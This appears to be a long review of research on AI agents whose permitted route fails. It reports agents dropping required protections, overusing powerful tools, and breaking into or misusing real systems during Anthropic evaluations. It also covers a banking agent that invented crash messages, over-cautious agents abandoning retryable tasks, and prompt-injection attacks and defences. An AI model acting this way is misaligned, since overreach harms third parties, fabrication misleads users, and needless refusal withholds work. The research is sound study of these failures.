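Ma and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on twelve tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying a database. Each task explicitly required a protection, such as keeping a copy of a file before changing it. In some runs nothing failed, in others a fault occurred at random, and in the rest the researchers made the protective service fail temporarily. They checked the files, uploads and queries to see whether the protection was in place, rather than relying on the agents' reports.

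Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. Agents dropped the protection after a fault in 41 of the 249 targeted runs (16.5%) and in 9 of the 247 random ones (3.6%). Part of this gap exists because agents encountered the two kinds of fault at different rates. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents dropped the protection, they still completed the task, so a developer who checked only for task completion would have missed most of these failures.

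Agents also left out the protection in 84 of the 251 runs in which nothing failed. In total, it was missing in 123 runs with a targeted fault and 92 with a random one. Excluding the cases that followed a fault leaves 82 and 83, almost the same as the 84 without any fault. So about a third of runs lacked protection regardless of faults, and the targeted fault added roughly another sixth of runs. Blocking the permitted route caused harm in this experiment, but less than agents' neglect of the requirement did.

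The models behind these averages behaved very differently. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. For Qwen Plus, the share of unprotected runs was 58 percentage points higher with a targeted fault than with no fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped the protection after a fault, but it went ahead without protection from the outset in 25 of its 36 targeted runs and never completed a task with the protection in place.

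A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, varied how long the fault lasted and what the agent learned about it. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service failed once, 16 when it failed twice, and 20 when it failed three times. This is consistent with the model trying again at first and then giving up on the permitted route. But Qwen Plus dropped the protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs under the same conditions, so persistence of the fault doesn't matter for every model.

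Clearer error messages made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message listed the step as failed, and in 48 of 142 when it listed the status as unknown. In 68 runs, agents continued planning unprotected operations after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was not in place. The Swissair pilots, by contrast, misjudged their situation because they couldn't see the fire.

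The results don't show why the agents went ahead. An agent might give the task priority over the protection, or it might not recognize that a failed scan leaves the requirement unmet. Ma and colleagues can rule out one innocent explanation, that the agent had queued the risky action before it learned of the fault, because every such failure in the second experiment followed a new response from the model after the error arrived.

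In a third experiment, the protective service failed the first three times an agent called it, but every agent had other legitimate ways to meet the requirement. Without ARGUS, the safeguard that Ma and colleagues designed, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks, but it kept the protection in only 19 and used a workaround in the other 17. Qwen Plus completed 30 tasks and kept the protection in 7.

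An attacker could exploit this without injecting a malicious prompt, so defences against prompt injection wouldn't help. If several applications share a limited allowance of scans, an attacker who controls one of them could use up the allowance and wait for another company's agent to upload something unscanned.

### Reaching for more powerful tools

When a tool fails, an agent may also turn to one with more access than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can do the job, so an agent never needs the extra power. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. The standard tools make the change through the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. The powerful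 tools skip that process, for example by writing directly to the employee database.

Yang and colleagues made the standard tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted how often it used a powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

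GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often after standard tools failed. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, compared with 13 after one standard tool had failed and 35 after two had failed. The shrinking list of untried tools explains little of this sevenfold increase. An agent picking at random among untried tools would choose a powerful one 50% of the time at first and 75% of the time after two failures.

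Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two models with a published method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. A Qwen model's score on a standard test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its premature use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The Mistral model's premature use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense, because a model can learn to recognize a harmful request without learning how to carry out a harmless one. Training aimed directly at premature tool use worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%.

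In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. In their version, the first call to each standard tool failed and any later call to it succeeded. They also recorded whether the agent finished the task, which distinguishes stopping from finding a legitimate route. The table shows the share of scenarios that ended each way when the agent had no special instructions about privilege.

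| Model | Finished with standard tools only | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | Used a powerful tool after trying every standard one | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 2% | 6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 6% | 10% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 13% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19% | 38% | 39% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4% | 19% | 44% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 18% | 69% | 7% |
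| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 63% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 57% | 14% | 23% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly cautious on the original measure, which counts its use of a powerful tool in only 18% of scenarios. It used one in another 69% after each standard tool had failed once. Those additional uses were all avoidable, since calling any standard tool a second time would have worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, received three temporary errors, then stopped and reported the failure. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This is the honest response that designers say they want, but it left four out of five tasks unfinished, though a second attempt would have completed them. Not every unfinished task reflects such caution. DeepSeek-v3.2 ended about a third of scenarios without calling any tool, and Llama-3.1-8B often responded to an error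 by calling a tool that didn't exist.

A short calculation shows why an agent should usually retry before doing anything else. Let *q* be the probability that a retry works, *c* the cost of retrying, and *R* the extra expected harm from using the powerful tool. For an agent that would otherwise use the powerful tool, retrying first saves *qR* on average and costs *c*, so it is worthwhile whenever

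*qR* > *c*.

A retry usually takes only a few seconds, so even a small chance of success justifies it. For an agent that would otherwise stop, *R* is the value of the unfinished task, and the same inequality applies. The exceptions are actions, such as payments, that might have taken effect despite the error, because retrying could carry them out twice.

Parkinson and colleagues also tried instructing agents to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry, or try another tool at the same level, before turning to a more powerful one. This instruction cut GPT-5.2's use of powerful tools from 16% of scenarios to 5%, and Kimi's from 87% to 69%. It also raised the share of tasks that Claude finished with standard tools from 12% to 30%. The basic prompt had already allowed agents to retry after a failure, but Claude was more likely to do so when told to.

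On most models, labelling each tool with its level of privilege changed the order in which the agent tried its tools more than it changed the final outcome. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with no guidance tried one standard tool and then switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before using the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it called the first standard tool again and finished the task.

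ToolPrivBench measures overreach within an agent's permissions, which is a milder fault than breaking a rule. The agents were allowed to use all six tools, and their basic prompt told them they could try alternatives when a tool failed. A model that writes directly to a database in this test might well obey a clear ban on doing so. Still, tool failures caused most of the overreach. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of scenarios when nothing failed and in 70% when the standard tools failed on the first call. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate rose from 6% to 88%.

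### Workarounds on real systems

In simulations nobody gets hurt, and a model may behave differently when it treats the task as a game. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude affected real websites. It sorts them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
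- Claude reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee.
- Claude got around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the details to avoid exposing weaknesses in these systems. It judged the cases had minimal impact.

Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The cases involving data behind a fee and the limited fetch tool fit that description well. In both, the agent met a restriction during an ordinary task and treated it as another technical problem. Both resemble Claude Code's search for other credentials after a login error.

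The best-known case did not involve a blocked route. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and this page had a form for tips. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October. A narrower interface that could not submit forms would have prevented this, and it is hard to see how that restriction could have backfired.

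Ambiguity played a part in other cases too. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have occurred if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Clearer tasks alone can't solve the problem, because people give Claude ambiguous ones every day. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This restricts what agents can reach, which is sensible for tests that don't need the real internet.

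Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a research model could not reach its assigned fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and eventually compromised a real company's application. In another part of the same run, it stopped after noticing that it had entered a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

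Claude had good reason to be confused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told during the tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that believes everything around it is part of an exercise has little reason to treat an unexpected system as off limits. Claude behaved better once it noticed the mismatch. The confusion doesn't excuse its earlier behaviour, since a missing target is a reason to report that the test is broken.

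We can't estimate how often agents work around a block from these incidents, because Anthropic looked for cases that went wrong. It searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably contained no opportunity for such an attack, so dividing four by 481 million would give a nearly meaningless rate.

A published monitoring figure is similarly hard to judge without knowing how often the agent faces a block. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). If 1% of completions involve a block, the agent works around it in less than 1% of those cases. But if only one completion in 1,000 involves a block, that share could be almost 10%. In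 a separate risk report, Anthropic noted that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, though it did not believe that the model had dangerous goals of its own.

Rates can be far higher in demanding tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. A model can exceed a test's scope without first being blocked, so these runs are as much evidence of how agents act when boundaries are loose as of how they act when the permitted route is blocked.

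### Inventing an excuse

An agent that has no tool for getting past a block can still mislead the person it is talking to. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* discusses a mild form of this in Claude models, which may say they can't do something when they are actually declining to do it.

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a study by three researchers at the bank JPMorgan, began with an incident in a test of a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A user kept demanding billing information without giving the required one-time password, then threatened that the model's connection would die. The agent replied with what looked like an error message from a crashed program. It gave two more such messages, then went back to normal when the user offered the password.

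Rodríguez and colleagues believe that the agent invented the errors. The messages support this view because they contain memory addresses with the letter "w", which real addresses never include. A real fault is also possible, because a Microsoft content filter blocked some of the team's later experimental prompts as attempted attacks, and blocking a request can cause an error. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the bank has not released the full data or code.

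The researchers then tried to produce such behaviour on purpose. They used software to block a GPT-4o agent from opening a customer's billing records, while a second model played the increasingly frustrated customer. They raised the pressure in steps, each adding to the agent's prompt or removing a truthful way to end the conversation.

| Level | What the researchers changed | Turns with fabrication |
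|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Nothing at first, then a threat to replace the agent, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at excuses | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | A dashboard that warned of rule violations, such as leaking data | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | No billing data in the prompt, and a check for dropping the assigned character | 8 of 60 |
| 6 | A statement that the agent did not know the bank's policies | 4 of 30 |
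| 7 | A ban on retracting earlier claims, with examples of excuses | 29 of 60 |

At level 5, the agent's prompt described a customer record that was still loading. The agent told the customer about an "audit restriction", and later about a slow hand-off between the main record system and a billing module. Neither was in its prompt. At level 7, the prompt contained fragments of error messages, and the agent filled them out into specific faults it claimed to see on its screen.

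The level 7 figure is weak evidence of spontaneous deception. By then the prompt had permitted plausible explanations, hinted at excuses, supplied examples and forbidden the agent to take anything back. An agent that makes up an excuse under those conditions is close to following instructions. The level 5 results are more informative because the agent invented details that nobody had suggested. But the earlier permission and hints were still in place, so the study can't show what the agent would have done without them.

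However, the agent had the hints at level 3 and fabricated nothing, apparently because it could still admit to being an AI or send the customer to another department. This supports Rodríguez and colleagues' argument that removing honest options contributed to the fabrication, although their design changed too many things at once to show how much.

Results also varied between sessions. The researchers ran eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, half at level 5 and half at level 7. The agent fabricated information in six of them, in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. It did so most with a simulated customer who got it to promise help and then held it to the promise. It fabricated nothing in the two sessions with a customer who asked technical questions. The first fabrication usually came after more than ten turns, and many real customers would have hung up by then.

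Correct information did not always stop the agent from fabricating once it had begun. When the researchers inserted the customer's real balance into the agent's prompt, the agent used the figure if it had not yet fabricated anything, but ignored it and kept fabricating if it had already done so for three or more turns. There were only six of these trials, each under different conditions, so the result needs replication. But it resembles Gamage's suggestion about bullet points that a model's earlier responses can act as examples for its later ones.

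The researchers also tested agents in five divisions of the bank. They report that the compliance agent was the only one that did not fabricate at level 5, because its formal phrases, such as "this matter is under review", let it decline without inventing anything. However, the paper's appendix includes a fabricated explanation from the compliance agent at level 5, so the exception may not be real. If it is real, it is good evidence for the value of giving agents an honest way to decline.

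All the controlled results come from one older model, and newer models may behave differently. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that ordinary companies create similar conditions when they tell an agent to stay in character, restrict its data and forbid it to redirect customers. During a routine outage, the agent then has nothing true that it is allowed to say. Their experiment makes this plausible, but they did not test it in real customer service.

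The study doesn't support simply loosening the rules. During the 360 turns without fabrication, the agent leaked data from its prompt 62 times. At level 4, the restrictions on data stopped the leaks, and the study still recorded no fabrications. By that count, the best results came from an agent with firm limits on its data and some honest ways to decline. The count is lenient, though, because the researchers mention that the agent had already begun to cite audit restrictions at level 4, and they treat such claims as borderline.

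Rodríguez and colleagues never tested the most useful combination, an agent with no access to the billing data and full permission to admit that it can't help. At level 5, they removed the data, which made it impossible to leak, but they also began to penalise the agent for dropping its character. Without that penalty, the agent might neither leak nor lie, which they could test by rerunning level 5 with only that change.

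## Do narrow interfaces make AI agents worse at their tasks?

An agent can stay within every limit and still be of little use, like the cautious Claude model that left four out of five tasks unfinished after temporary errors. A narrow interface may also lower an agent's success rate when no tool fails. Two experiments from 2024 seemed to give conflicting results on this.

### Two results from 2024

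In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested an interface designed for language models that repair software. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs reported in real Python projects. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, fixed 11% of them through an ordinary command line and 18% through the SWE-agent interface.

The command line made small edits awkward because the model had to rewrite the whole file or write a search-and-replace command, and neither method displayed the result. SWE-agent added a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and a command that replaced chosen lines and displayed the new version. If an edit introduced a serious syntax error, the software discarded it and displayed the reason. Without the editing command, the success rate fell to 10.3%, and without the syntax check it fell to 15%. The check mattered because mistakes led to more mistakes. A model starting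 an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it right, but only 57.2% after a failed attempt.

SWE-agent still let the model use ordinary shell commands, so the experiment shows the value of better actions rather than fewer.

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that agents did better with a freer interface. Agents usually called tools one at a time by filling in a fixed format. CodeAct, their method, has the model instead write a short Python program that calls the tools. On 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 74.4% of the time with code, compared with 52.4% and 53.7% with two fixed formats. It also needed about two fewer turns when using code.

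A program can repeat a call for every item in a list and pass one tool's result to the next in a single action, whereas fixed-format calls require the model to do each step separately. When Wang and colleagues tested single calls, which leave nothing to combine, GPT-4 Turbo did better with one of the fixed formats (82.7%) than with code (76.7%).

These findings are compatible because SWE-agent and CodeAct both replaced a series of small, error-prone steps with one larger action, and neither took away anything the agent needed.

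### Minimal agents and better models

As models improved, some developers removed most of the specialised tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent scored at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bugs, using only the command line. We can't tell from that score whether a richer interface would have done better.

*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs using the same two DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent fixed about 58.5% of the bugs and mini-SWE-agent 55.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The purpose-built interface raised the success rate by only about 5% in relative terms, compared with 64% in 2024.

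On 80 tasks from another benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, SWE-agent led by 17.5 points with one model and 21 with the other. So interface design still matters with better models. Models may have seen the older SWE-bench bugs and their fixes in training, which would shrink any difference between interfaces on that benchmark. The agents also differ in their instructions and in how they manage long sessions, so their tools may not explain the whole gap.

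In other comparisons, agents built for coding did better by an even wider margin. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini fixed 54% of 50 bugs with SWE-agent and 6% with a general-purpose agent. In a pilot for *AgentBetta* (2026), SWE-agent succeeded in 75% of runs and a minimal agent in 6.25%, though the pilot had only eight tasks, each run twice. A general-purpose agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its tools, such as instructions that don't suit large codebases.

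Even a fixed sequence of steps can work well if the tasks are similar enough. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes Agentless, a system that replaces the agent's choices with three stages: locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. Agentless performed competitively on software repair, where most tasks need those stages in that order.

### A few general tools or many specific ones

Office software is a harder test for fixed tools because its tasks vary more. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Some agents had a published set of tools for the platform, while others had a command line from which they could send any request to the platform's programming interface. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

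| Platform | Tools on the list | Success with the list | Success with the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The shortest tool list came closest to the command line. Its seven tools could create, read, change or delete any type of record, while most of the 83 ServiceNow tools did one specific job. As in Ashby's law, the number of possible actions matters more than the number of tools. When a user asked for an iPad, the ServiceNow agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool to order it, so it created a support ticket instead.

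Missing tools caused the largest part of the gap. Agents also did worse with the listed tools on tasks those tools could in principle complete, because the tools limited which fields agents could set and which searches they could run. Giving agents a single generic tool for sending requests to the platform removed nearly all of the difference, so the advantage came mostly from flexible access rather than from the command line.

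Bechard and colleagues used the lists as published and did not add missing tools, so a more complete list could do better. Their result is evidence only against the lists companies can readily get.

### Removing confusion and removing needed actions

Narrowing an interface can raise or lower an agent's overall success rate. That rate is *cs*, where *c* is the share of tasks that the interface makes possible and *s* is the agent's success rate on those tasks. Removing distracting options can raise *s*, but removing needed actions lowers *c*.

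Suppose every task is possible with a general interface, but only 80% are possible with a narrow one. A weak model might succeed on 40% of tasks with the general interface and on 70% of the possible tasks with the narrow one. The narrow interface is better for this model because it raises the overall success rate to 56%. If a stronger model's rates are 90% and 95%, the narrow interface lowers its overall rate from 90% to 76%. The stronger model gains less from the narrow interface because the general one confuses it less, but it still can't do the tasks that require missing actions. This fits Bechard's results, in which the tool lists lowered all four models' scores by between 35 and 40 points.

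Removing a tool can help an agent, as it did during SWE-agent's development. One early search tool showed matches one at a time, and the model often looked through every match until it ran out of money or room in its input. The model fixed 12% of the bugs with this tool and 15.7% with no special search tool. The syntax check also restricted the agent by preventing it from saving badly broken code, but the agent rarely needs to do that.

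Adding an interface can also lower an agent's success rate. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks with the command line that it failed with a browser, and 51 with a browser that it failed with the command line. An agent that always picked the right interface would have succeeded on 89.1% of tasks. With both available, Sonnet succeeded on 72.1%, slightly less than with either alone. It often used the browser for jobs that would have taken only a few commands, and sometimes ran out of turns. The more capable Claude Opus 4.6 benefited from having both, succeeding on 83.0% of tasks, compared with 79.1% and 77.6% with the single interfaces.

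Narrowing may also help in long projects where an early mistake ruins later work. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about drug discovery in *Mozi*, where choosing the wrong protein at the start can waste hours of simulation. Their system gives each agent only the tools for its role and fixes the order of the main stages, but leaves simpler tasks flexible. It outperformed existing systems on their benchmark, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing because the system also revises its plans and pauses for human review.

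### The price of security

Designers may accept some failures in exchange for protection against prompt injection. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, splits the agent into two models. One takes the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads any outside data. The other reads emails, web pages and files, but cannot call tools. Text in an email can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

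Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office with messaging, banking and travel services. It contains 70 tools and 97 user tasks (*AgentDojo*, 2024). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted it for teams of agents by dividing the tools among specialists that a coordinating agent directs. The division did not itself reduce success. Without a defence, five models had an average success rate of 71.0% in the original version and 71.7% in the team version. Each specialist had only a few tools, but the team as a whole still had all of them.

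They then added CaMeL to each agent. One agent could still paste text from a web page into its instructions to another, which would trust it. A stricter version, multi-CaMeL, closes this gap by passing such text separately from the instructions. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack, and how often attacks succeeded without a defence.

| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, CaMeL | Completed, multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence |
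|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (excluding refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. The models that were most vulnerable without these defenses also lost the most task performance. GPT-5.5's task score fell by 13 to 21 points with no measured security benefit, although stronger attacks might have succeeded without CaMeL, and CaMeL provides a structural guarantee that testing can't establish. More capable models don't always lose less performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Fable 5 lost 21 points with CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 lost only 5.

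Completion rates during attacks would be harder to interpret, because an attack can make the task impossible for any agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes an AgentDojo case in which the attack replaces the details of a bill that the agent is supposed to pay.

Most of the lost tasks required a step that became apparent only after the agent had read something. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill's file contains a note that a corrected bill is in another folder. An ordinary agent can open that folder, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already included that possibility. The protection itself causes this loss, because the rule that stops an attacker's text from adding a step also stops a legitimate correction from adding one.

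A fixed plan can also lead to wrong answers. In several of the maintenance tasks, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinating agent had written its program before it saw this reply, and sometimes carried on as if the data were right.

Small differences in how well agents plan ahead can have large effects on their success rates. If a task has three steps that depend on what the agent reads, and the plan allows for each with probability *f*, the plan covers the whole task with probability *f*³, which is 86% when *f* is 0.95 and 49% when *f* is 0.79. With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 kept 85% of its original success rate and GPT-4.1 kept 49%. Real tasks are less uniform, but a modest difference in planning could produce a gap this large.

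Tool filtering is a simpler defence. The model chooses tools for the task before it reads any outside data, and the software removes the rest. The agent can still change its plan, but only with the tools it kept, so it fails at tasks that turn out to need another. Attacks that use only those tools can still succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL gave much better security than tool filtering in earlier AgentDojo tests.

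Limiting what an agent can reach also makes it less successful at its tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks. Its strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to approved websites. Under that policy, success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). The policy made seven tasks impossible, which accounts for about five points of each drop.

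On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which alone lowered success to 66.9%. Agents seldom gave up early and more often ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that the agents usually built a missing tool from its source code or found substitute data, and that the typical cost roughly tripled. These workarounds broke no rules, because the operating system enforced the limits throughout.

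### Tasks the designers did not foresee

Davidovich and colleagues come close to testing for brittleness. They restricted the agents without telling them and checked whether each task's standard solution still worked. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On 32 tasks where it failed but another solution existed, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The agents had done about equally well on both groups before the restrictions, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the result.

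But every agent in that study had a command line, which gave it many possible actions when something unexpected happened. The agents still solved more than half of the affected tasks. The results don't show how agents with a short tool list would have done.

Bechard and colleagues tested short lists on tasks that the lists' designers had not planned for. The collapse on ServiceNow looks like brittleness, but the study has no matching set of tasks that the designers had planned for, so we can't tell whether the lists fail only on unexpected tasks or were poor to begin with.

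A direct test would have one team write a tool list for one batch of tasks and another team write a second batch without seeing the list. Agents would then attempt both batches with the list and with a command line. If success fell from 80% on the first batch to 40% on the second with the list, but only from 75% to 65% with the command line, the list would be brittle. If it fell equally with both, the second batch would be harder. None of these studies makes that comparison.

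## How far does evidence about human operators carry over to AI agents?

Few studies have directly tested AI agents for brittleness, so much of the case against narrow interfaces still rests on studies of nurses, pilots and reactor crews.

The argument for applying those studies to agents is that a procedure written in advance eventually doesn't fit the work, because the work varies in ways the writer did not foresee. This can happen whether a person or an AI agent follows the procedure. Ashby's law also applies to both, since its regulator could be a person, a thermostat or a language model.

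Ordinary software has the same problem. *DUCTILE* (2026), a study of engineering analysis in aerospace, describes automated workflows that become brittle when someone updates a tool, revises the requirements or reorganises the company. It proposes a language-model agent that adapts the workflow while trusted, fixed tools do the calculations. The agent handled variations in input that break conventional automation.

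Any operator can face situations that the rules don't fully cover, and an AI agent can sometimes fill that gap. The human studies also suggest that skilled people often fill it well, but doing so depends on the operator.

### Acting correctly in the wrong world

Woods (2025) warns in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* about literal-minded machines, which can't tell whether their model of the world matches the real one. Such a machine does the right thing for the situation it assumes and causes harm because the real situation is different. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Dekker and Woods argue that this risk grows as people deploy more autonomous systems.

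Woods traces the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950, but Wiener's emphasis was different. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called a decision-making machine literal-minded if it could not learn. He thought a machine that could learn was no safer, because nothing would oblige it to decide as people would. In a later book, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too, delivering what people asked for even when they meant something else.

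Wiener also saw that rules written in advance require the designer of a goal-seeking machine to foresee every step, whereas people usually look a little way ahead and adjust as difficulties arise. Fail-safe devices help mainly against dangers that designers already recognise and understand.

Woods describes a machine that is wrong about the state of the world, while Wiener describes one that may have the wrong priorities. Better information should fix the first problem but not the second. Anthropic's experiments on four incidents help distinguish the two problems.

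### Four exercises with a false premise

Each incident happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts wrongly said there was no internet access, and none listed the systems in scope. Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, covers seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. An outside system ran the software, and the model used login details from that system to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one because their names were nearly identical. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system while looking for its target, which the exercise had shut down.

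An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and broke into a third party's system.

Anthropic at first largely accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation. In July, when three cases were known, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated them as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had identified two faults in the models themselves. They interpreted evidence selectively to justify an action (biased reasoning), and they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

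The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. At one point it reasoned that uploading to the real library would be an attack and unacceptable, then decided that the library was probably simulated.

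### What clearer evidence changed

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's runs from chosen points and changed what the model saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of reruns from one point, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of those reruns, the same as before. It abandoned its original route in every rerun only when a line in the tool results explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

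Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and its mistake was about permission. It acted against the company's website in about 69% of unaltered reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing a long-established business. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

In the original run, the research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. But in reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was partly luck. When the researchers inserted a statement that the company was real into the model's reasoning, it stopped every time.

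Woods's account therefore only partly fits the incidents. All the models were wrong about something, but a more accurate picture changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, until only one interpretation of the evidence was possible. One weakness of the reruns is that each began with the model's earlier misbehaviour already in the session, which may have encouraged more.

A related incident provides similar evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's attempted attack on outsiders during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

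### Can we trust an agent to improvise?

These incidents raise a serious objection to applying resilience engineering to agents. The field values adaptation because it expects operators to improvise sensibly most of the time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls human variability "an indispensable asset". Mythos 5 adapted readily, trying other routes to the code library for hours after one failed. More room to adapt would have given it more ways to cause harm.

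The objection is strong, but Anthropic found these cases by searching for harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents improvise badly. The models were also performing an offensive task without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In 120 runs of increasing difficulty reported in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), agents shifted from recovering by themselves towards relying more on people.

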